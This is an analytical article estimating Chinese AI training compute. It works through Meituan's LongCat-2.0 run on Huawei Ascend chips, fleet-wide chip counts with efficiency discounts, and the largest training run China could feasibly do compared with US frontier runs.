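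Dividing the work this way creates data traffic, which the superpods help to carry. Every machine in a superpod has a fast connection to every other. Between superpods, data travels over RoCE, which sends it directly from one machine's memory to another's over Ethernet. Meituan says the superpods raised pre-training throughput by about 30%. This supports Huawei's strategy of compensating for weak chips with good links, although Meituan doesn't say what setup it compared them with.

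Meituan also changed the model's design to suit the chips. LongCat-2.0 uses a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention, which makes a chip fetch selected tokens from scattered places in memory. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that these scattered reads used only about 4.5% of the peak memory bandwidth on Meituan's accelerators. Zan and colleagues therefore reserved part of the selection for the start of the text and the most recent tokens, which the chip can read in long unbroken stretches. They also let neighboring layers share one selection, so the model selects tokens half as often.

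### A run without rollbacks

Meituan reports that it never had to restore an earlier version of the model because training had gone wrong, and that no sudden jump in the training error was permanent. If true, this is significant for a cluster of 50,000 chips, because silent errors are hard to trace. To guard against them, Meituan used operations that give identical results every time, tested for flipped bits in memory, and added numbers in a fixed tree-shaped order. It concedes that its chips are slower than the world's best but considers them accurate enough for training, according to *三年蛰伏、匿名冲榜杀进全球前三，美团龙猫2.0能否改写“万亿级”参数模型国产算力新叙事？* (赵, 2026).

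On ordinary interruptions, Meituan says only that it cut daily failures by more than 70%. It also says it raised MFU by a factor of 1.5. Cunningham credits Huawei with the same two figures, but both 赵 and 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, attribute them to the LongCat team, so this is probably a single claim. xyzlabs adds that MFU exceeded 30%, but that figure seems to come from the Shenzhen institute's work on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which 赵 describes in the same article.

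### Reworking the estimate

By the six-FLOP rule, the arithmetic for LongCat-2.0 came to:

*6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3.5 × 10¹³) = 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs*

Cunningham estimates that this took 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. That is an average of 69 trillion FLOP/s per chip over the whole run. A 910B rated at 320 trillion FLOP/s, with the assumed MFU of 30%, would need productive time of about 71% to reach that average, which is near the top of Cunningham's range of 40% to 75%.

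Meituan's own figures allow a check that doesn't depend on an assumed MFU. 杨 reports that the cluster steadily processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day. At exactly 1 trillion, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, which agrees with "just over a month". Each of the 50,000 chips then delivered:

*6 × (4.8 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² / (86,400 × 50,000) = 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s*

That is 67 trillion FLOP/s, which is believable and close to Cunningham's result. By the same rule, Huawei got 56 trillion from each 910B on Pangu Ultra MoE. Meituan's figures all come from Meituan itself, so their agreement with one another doesn't prove them, but invented figures probably wouldn't be so close to Huawei's.

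(Copies of the model card disagree about the total. One gives "millions of accelerator-hours", while i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* has accelerator-days. Days must be right. If the run had taken only 5 million hours, each chip would have had to deliver 560 trillion FLOP/s, far more than a 910B can do.)

Cunningham's estimate of 33 days is probably about right, but partly for the wrong reasons. Pangu's reported MFU of 30% falls to 17% under the six-FLOP rule, so combining 30% with a six-FLOP total overstates the chips' speed while they are running. With an MFU of 22% and 95% productive time, the run would also take about 35 days. In that case, LongCat's cluster would have run more slowly between faults than Cunningham assumed, but lost much less time to them.

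The next table gives the length of the run in days under different assumptions. The figures are based on ratings of 320 trillion FLOP/s for a 910B and 780 trillion for a 910C.

| MFU, % | Productive time, % | 50,000 910Bs | 25,000 910Cs | 50,000 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75 | 32 | 27 | 13 |
| 30 | 40 | 61 | 50 | 25 |
| 20 | 95 | 38 | 31 | 16 |
| 20 | 75 | 49 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 40 | 91 | 75 | 37 |

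A run on 910Bs that was both inefficient and unreliable would be unlikely to finish in "just over a month". With 25,000 910Cs, ordinary performance would be enough to finish in that time. If Meituan had 50,000 whole 910Cs, they delivered less than 9% of their rated speed, which would be poor even compared with the 11.67% that the Shenzhen institute got before tuning.

Whichever chips Meituan used, its cluster delivered about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, as much as 9,700 of DeepSeek's H800s. Meituan needed five of its devices to match one H800. If the devices were 910Bs, the BF16 ratings alone would suggest three per H800.

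### How large the run was

LongCat-2.0 took about three times as much computing as either DeepSeek-V3 or Meituan's previous large model. That earlier Meituan model has 27 billion active parameters, and according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the company trained it on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days.

LongCat's training run used less than half the estimated compute of Kimi K3's, but the K3 estimate is uncertain. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained K3 on, so Cunningham assumed 35 trillion tokens, the same as LongCat. If Moonshot used twice as many, K3's training compute would be double the estimate.

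The largest American runs are far bigger. xAI's Grok 4 came out a year before LongCat-2.0 and used 50 times as much training compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, including reinforcement learning.

| Size of run | FLOPs | Time on Meituan's cluster at the LongCat-2.0 rate |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 35 days |
| Kimi K3, estimated | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 83 days |
| Reporting threshold in the 2023 US order on AI | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | nearly a year |
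| Grok 4, estimated | 5 × 10²⁶ | nearly 5 years |

Huang is right about runs of LongCat's size, and probably about runs of K3's size. Meituan did combine more chips, and it trained a working model in a reasonable time. But a run of 10²⁵ FLOPs can't disprove ChinaTalk's claim about larger runs. To complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in three months, Meituan would need about four times the throughput, from more or better devices, and nobody has shown what MFU and reliability would be on an Ascend cluster that large.

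The newer Ascends should help. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do a K3-sized run in about 49 days (range 33 to 146), while 50,000 GB300s would need about five days.

### How good the model is

In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 was among the leading models at programming. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 58.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.2. It trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of web research, science questions and following instructions.

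Cunningham reports less favorable results from third-party benchmarks, which place the model near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, well short of the leaders. Before the launch, an anonymous version became one of the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, but that version was free, so its popularity is ambiguous evidence of the model's quality.

Data, design and post-training also affect a model's quality, and Meituan is a newer AI developer than DeepSeek, so a mediocre score wouldn't show that the chips had damaged the model. Isolating the chips' effect would require training the same model on Nvidia chips, and Meituan hasn't described doing so.

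### LongCat-2.5

Meituan followed up on November 2, 2026, with LongCat-2.5, which has the same number of parameters but can also process images. *美团发布LongCat-2.5大模型，“国芯国模”实现新突破* (秦, 2026) reports that Meituan again did all the training on Chinese chips, including several trillion tokens of training with texts of up to a million tokens each.

LongCat-2.5 builds on LongCat-2.0, and Meituan may have continued training the older model instead of starting over. If so, the new run was much smaller. Each trillion tokens of continued training takes about 3% as much arithmetic as all of LongCat-2.0's pre-training, plus the extra arithmetic for attention over such long texts. LongCat-2.5 would then be good evidence that Meituan can keep using its cluster, but not a second test of full-scale pre-training.

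智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026) reports that Meituan rearranged the work around its superpods because each accelerator still had less than 80 gigabytes of memory. In fine-tuning on long texts, throughput per device was 86% higher than with plain data parallelism. Plain data parallelism is a weak baseline for chips with so little memory, so the gain over a well-designed earlier setup was probably smaller.

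According to Caixin's *美团迭代国产芯片训练模型 模型主要服务公司主业* (2026), Meituan places the new model between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released in May and July. A lag of four to six months would be a strong result for Chinese chips. But outside testers rated LongCat-2.0 lower than Meituan did, and they may rate the new model lower too.

### What other Chinese developers used

Most of the best-known Chinese models of 2026 are not known to have been trained on Chinese chips. The table lists the most likely hardware for pre-training.

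| Developer and model | Likely hardware | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | Nvidia | Press reports and DeepSeek's use of FP8 |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 | Nvidia | Cunningham's judgment |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 | Huawei Ascend | Meituan's statements and press reports |
| Baidu Ernie 5.1 | Kunlunxin | 数智前线 |
| iFlytek Spark | Huawei Ascend | 数智前线 |
| Alibaba Qwen | Unclear | |
| Zhipu GLM-5.2 | Unclear | |

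Baidu's case could matter almost as much as Meituan's. 数智前线 reports that Baidu switched on a cluster of 34,000 Kunlunxin chips in April 2025 and used Kunlunxin chips to train Ernie 5.1. The run can't be compared with LongCat-2.0's without the number of active parameters, training tokens and training days. iFlytek has the longest record with Ascend chips. It started with a cluster of about 10,000 and has put much of a planned 30,000-chip successor into service.

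In May 2026, Alibaba's T-Head released the Zhenwu M890, a chip for both training and inference. This doesn't mean that Alibaba trained Qwen on it. An internet company that buys Cambricon's chips told 数智前线 that it used them only for inference.

Cunningham thinks Moonshot, like DeepSeek, still saves its Nvidia chips for its most important runs. Meituan chose Chinese chips partly to protect itself against a loss of supply, 数智前线 reports, whereas DeepSeek was racing to keep up with the frontier and already had software built for Nvidia.

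## A worked estimate for the whole fleet

China's AI chips have a combined BF16 rating of about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If they all trained models, they would deliver somewhat less than a quarter of that. A single training run can use only a small part of what they deliver.

### Counting the chips

Most of the counts below come from ChinaTalk's April 2026 inventory, which roughly covers chips that reached China by the end of 2025. Its Ascend figures follow You and colleagues, who had to choose between conflicting estimates. For 2025, the brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 910Cs and Bloomberg reported about 300,000, but You and colleagues settled on about 600,000 because SemiAnalysis had given a higher figure with much more detail. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts shipments of all Ascends at 1.31 million for 2024 and 2025 together, 5% above the 1.25 million used here.

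Epoch AI has newer figures for smuggling and for Huawei's 2026 output. ChinaTalk put smuggled chips at 452,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch used indictments and press reports about chips that went missing abroad, along with reports on the dealers who sell them inside China. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the estimate depends mainly on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch assumes could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

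Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026: 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs. The estimate covers the full year, so some of these chips won't be running in December.

The inventory has no H200s. Nvidia had shipped none to China by January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero. ChinaTalk does count about 35,500 AMD chips, but the table below leaves them out because they are too few to matter. (ChinaTalk rates AMD's China model at two-thirds of an H100, which can't be right, because a chip that fast would have been illegal to sell there.)

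The estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's median for these is about 1 million H100-equivalents, which would raise the training total by about half. Distance from engineers in Beijing hardly affects training on these chips, because they exchange data with one another inside the foreign data center. ChinaTalk's argument that latency may rule them out for large training runs is therefore weak.

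### From ratings to training

In the table, "measured" means the middle value follows from a developer's report on a large run with that chip. "Inferred" means it comes from a similar chip or indirect evidence, and "guessed" means there is little evidence of either kind. All the chip counts are inferred. Totals are in units of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and MFU follows the six-FLOP rule.

| Chip | Number | BF16 rating, trillion FLOP/s | Rated total | MFU, %: low / middle / high | Productive time, % | Delivered: low / middle / high |
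|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 116,000 | 989 | 115 | 20 / 35 / 40, measured | 90, inferred | 21 / 36 / 41 |
| H20 | 1.5 million | 148 | 221 | 25 / 40 / 60, guessed | 90, inferred | 50 / 80 / 120 |
| A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 312 | 99 | 20 / 35 / 40, inferred | 90, inferred | 18 / 31 / 36 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 989 | 653 | 20 / 35 / 40, inferred | 80, guessed | 104 / 183 / 209 |
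| Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 320 | 192 | 12 / 25 / 34, inferred | 75, inferred | 17 / 36 / 49 |
| Ascend 910C, made by 2025 | 650,000 | 780 | 507 | 12 / 25 / 34, inferred | 75, inferred | 46 / 95 / 129 |
| Ascend 910C, made in 2026 | 430,000 | 780 | 335 | 12 / 25 / 34, inferred | 75, inferred | 30 / 63 / 86 |
| Ascend 950PR and 950DT | 1.07 million | 500 | 535 | 12 / 25 / 34, guessed | 75, guessed | 48 / 100 / 136 |
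| Nine smaller Chinese makers | 1.2 million | about 170 | 201 | 10 / 20 / 30, guessed | 75, guessed | 15 / 30 / 45 |
| Total | | | 2,860 | | | 349 / 655 / 851 |

The H800's 35% is DeepSeek's result for V3. It already includes the gain from training partly in FP8, so adding a bonus for FP8 would count that gain twice. Smuggled chips get less productive time than other Nvidia chips because their owners can't rely on Nvidia for repairs.

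For the Ascends, the evidence supports the product of MFU and productive time better than it supports either factor alone. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 run delivered about 21% of the chips' rated speed if it used 910Bs, or about 17% if it used half as many 910Cs. An MFU of 25% and productive time of 75% give 19%. Other combinations would also fit, such as Huawei's reported 30% MFU with productive time of 60%, which assumes more failures.

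A rougher calculation, using only the H800s, the H20s, the 910Bs and the 910Cs made by 2025, shows that this choice matters little. These chips have a combined rating of about 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. With an MFU of 38% for H800s, 40% for H20s and 30% for Ascends, and productive time of 90% for Nvidia chips and 60% for Huawei chips, they deliver 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The table's middle values give 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the same chips.

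An official figure provides an outside check on the paper total. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's inventory links to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at the end of 2025. Excluding the 2026 Ascends, the table's total is 1.34 × 10²¹ FLOP/s without smuggled chips and 1.99 × 10²¹ with them. The official figure falls between these totals if it uses a 16-bit format.

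The discounts change what each chip is worth. The next table shows how many of each it takes to match one H800.

| Chip | By H100-equivalents | By delivered training |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Ascend 910B | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Ascend 910C | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Ascend 950 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

Counting in H100-equivalents overstates the Ascends' contribution, since they have 55% of the fleet's rated speed but do 45% of its training in the middle case. The H20 gains slightly from the discounts, but only because of a guess that it reaches a higher MFU than the H800. Yan and colleagues ran the one direct test, and the H20 did worse than the H800.

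### The same discounts for American chips

American clusters also fall short of their rated speed, so a fair comparison uses delivered throughput for both countries. With the discounts used for the H800, an American Nvidia cluster delivers 31.5% of its rating. An Ascend cluster delivers about 19%, so relative to Nvidia's chips, Huawei's are about 40% worse on delivered throughput than on rated speed.

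Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center that OpenAI uses, had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its rated BF16 speed is about 5.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, well below the combined 8.4 × 10²⁰ of the 1.08 million 910Cs in the table. After discounts, Abilene delivers 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the same as all those 910Cs together.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to a total of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The chips in the table that were in China by then add up to more, about 2.0 million, but after discounts OpenAI was slightly ahead, with 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s to China's 4.9 × 10²⁰.

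The correction changes China's share of the world total only slightly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China. If China's mix of chips delivers 25% of its rating and chips everywhere else deliver 31.5%, China's share of delivered training is about 8%.

MFU varies at least as much among American developers as it does between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's. The Information reports that an internal xAI memo gave the company's MFU as around 11%, on about 500,000 Nvidia chips. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43% to 46% for Meta and Google. A chip can run all day at an MFU of 11%, so xAI's figure does not mean that only 60,000 of its chips were in use, as Wccftech suggests. At 11%, xAI would get less from each unit of rated speed than is assumed for Ascends in the table.

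Mixing chips is also a problem outside China. xAI's older Memphis site, Colossus 1, has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips of several kinds, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design* reports that the mix made the site unsuitable for training xAI's Grok models. xAI has rented the site to Anthropic.

### If every chip trained

At the middle values, the whole fleet would deliver 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 5.1 × 10²⁷ FLOPs in 90 days. That is about ten times the estimate for Grok 4 and over 200 times the estimate for Kimi K3. Without the Ascends made in 2026, the total would fall by a quarter.

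No country would come close to this ceiling, since it assumes that every chip is installed and working and that none are used to run chatbots. It also adds together many separate clusters, which could not train one model together.

Estimates of actual training are far lower. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers use 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year for training and related research. At an MFU of 35%, that is 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Half of China's fleet at the end of 2025 could deliver about twenty times as much in a year. ChinaTalk scaled its figure up from DeepSeek's 2024 V3 run, so it may leave out many experiments and the growth since then. The gap could also mean that many chips are idle, or that the chip counts are too high.

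### After serving users

In the same article, ChinaTalk estimates how many chips China needs for inference by adding up demand from chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses, though it describes much of this as guesswork. The total is 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so inference requires 431,000. Training needs another 128,000, or 23% of the roughly 558,000 chips in service.

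ChinaTalk then divides the 558,000 by 20%, its guess at the share of China's chips in use at any given moment. This gives 2.8 million chips, almost exactly the total in its inventory when rented chips are included. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 558,000 already includes idle chips. Under ChinaTalk's own assumptions, only about 271,000 are busy at an average moment, and dividing that number by 20% gives 1.4 million. The split between training and inference doesn't depend on this step.

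OpenAI divided its 2025 computing about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. China's split could be anywhere between OpenAI's and the one ChinaTalk gives. How much computing remains for training also depends on which chips serve users.

| Chips used for serving | Left for training, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 77% of every kind, as ChinaTalk's figures imply | 150 |
| Half of every kind | 327 |
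| All H20s, 950PRs and smaller makers' chips, and no others | 474 |

In the last row, training loses 54% of all the chips but only 28% of its throughput. This case is idealized, because not all owners of H800s have H20s to serve their users with. Still, it is closer than an even split to what companies such as ByteDance and Tencent planned.

Whether those chips are enough depends on demand. Measured by memory bandwidth, the 1.5 million H20s are worth nearly 1.8 million H100s, about four times the 431,000 that ChinaTalk estimates serving required in early 2026. But ChinaTalk also considers 2-fold, 5-fold and 10-fold growth in use during the year. At 5-fold growth, serving would need the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s, more than the H20s could supply. At 10-fold, it would need 4.3 million, slightly more than the combined memory bandwidth of every legally bought Nvidia chip and every Ascend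 in the table. ChinaTalk doubts that use will grow so fast, and better software would reduce the number of chips needed. But a boom in AI agents could divert enough chips to serving to reduce training compute more than any plausible drop in MFU would.

The remaining throughput also has to cover experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If half the fleet's throughput goes to research and a fifth of that goes to final training runs, those runs get 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a tenth of the original total. That would be enough for about 20 runs the size of Kimi K3 every 90 days, if the chips were in the right places.

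### The largest single run

The table below estimates how much training one developer with one large cluster could do in 90 days, based on the middle values for each chip. The last row uses Cunningham's estimate that 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s would finish a run the size of Kimi K3 in five days.

| Chip | 50,000 chips, FLOPs | 100,000 chips, FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ascend 910B | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁵ |
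| Ascend 950DT | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Ascend 910C | 5.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| H800 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| GB300, for comparison | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 8.6 × 10²⁶ |

Meituan has already shown with its LongCat-2.0 run that a total close to the 910B figure is possible. At that run's rate, Meituan's cluster would do 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 90 days. The 950DT figure assumes BF16, and training in FP8 could yield up to twice as much. Cunningham's estimate for 50,000 950DTs works out to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, a little above the table's figure.

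The 910C rows correspond roughly to Huawei's Horinger site, which uses both 910Cs and 910Bs and has an estimated computing power equal to that of about 105,000 910Cs. About half of that is in the largest building. It is not known whether Huawei has ever run a single job across even one whole building.

The H800 rows are much less realistic. A cluster of 50,000 would need 43% of all the H800s China bought, and the largest run on such chips that ByteDance has described used 9,600. A cluster of 50,000 smuggled Blackwells would deliver more, about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, but reports collected by Epoch AI suggest that dealers usually sell them in lots of dozens to a few thousand. Some large schemes, such as the one alleged in the Supermicro indictment, moved tens of thousands of chips, but nobody outside them knows how many reached the same buyer.

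The run on 100,000 910Cs would use a little under a quarter of Grok 4's training compute, which is estimated at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Matching Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 440,000 910Cs in one cluster, or 41% of all the 910Cs in the table. The 100,000 chips could match it in 13 months, though by then the model's design would be out of date.

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and frontier models have advanced since. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says that the training compute of leading language models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. If that trend continued from Grok 4, the largest training runs of December 2026 would use 3.6 to 4.9 × 10²⁷ FLOPs. The run on 100,000 910Cs would then use only 2% to 3% as much compute as the largest American runs.

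That extrapolation could be off by several times, since no US company has published the figures for its newest models. But the hardware for such runs exists. Colossus 2, with about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, would need four to five months for one at the H800's efficiency, or more than a year at the 11% in xAI's memo.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values. The starting points are 655 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole fleet, 327 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s after half of each kind of chip is set aside for serving, and 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for a 90-day run on 50,000 910Cs.

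| Input and range | Whole fleet, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | After serving, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Largest run, 10²⁵ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 552–915 | 276–457 | No change |
| MFU of Ascends, 12% to 34% | 502–761 | 251–380 | 2.7–7.7 |
| Productive time of Ascends, 40% to 90% | 517–713 | 259–357 | 3.0–6.8 |
| MFU of H20s, 25% to 60% | 625–694 | 312–347 | No change |
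| MFU of H800s, 20% to 40% | 639–660 | 320–330 | No change |
| Chips used for serving, from 77% of every kind to only the weakest kinds | No change | 150–474 | No change |
| Size of the cluster, 25,000 to 100,000 chips | No change | No change | 2.8–11.4 |

The number of smuggled chips has the largest effect on the fleet's total. That number depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, so engineers can't settle it by measuring chips more carefully. The efficiency of the Ascends has the second-largest effect. If Bernstein's lower count of 910Cs for 2025 is right, the total falls by only about 37 × 10¹⁸, or 6%.

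The H800's MFU, the best-documented input, hardly affects the total because China has so few H800s. The H20's MFU is little more than a guess, but varying it across the full range from 25% to 60% changes the total by only about a tenth.

The throughput left for training depends most on which chips developers use for inference. Switching from ChinaTalk's split to one that uses only the weakest chips for inference more than triples it. A new shipment of H200s would have a smaller effect. Each 100,000 would add about 31 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, close to what all of China's H800s deliver but only 5% of the fleet's total.

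The size of the largest run depends most on how many matching chips one developer can put in one cluster. The table doesn't account for larger clusters stopping more often. If going from 50,000 to 100,000 910Cs cut productive time from 75% to 60%, the larger run would reach 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs instead of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The number of smuggled chips in the country dominates the first column but doesn't affect a run on Ascends.
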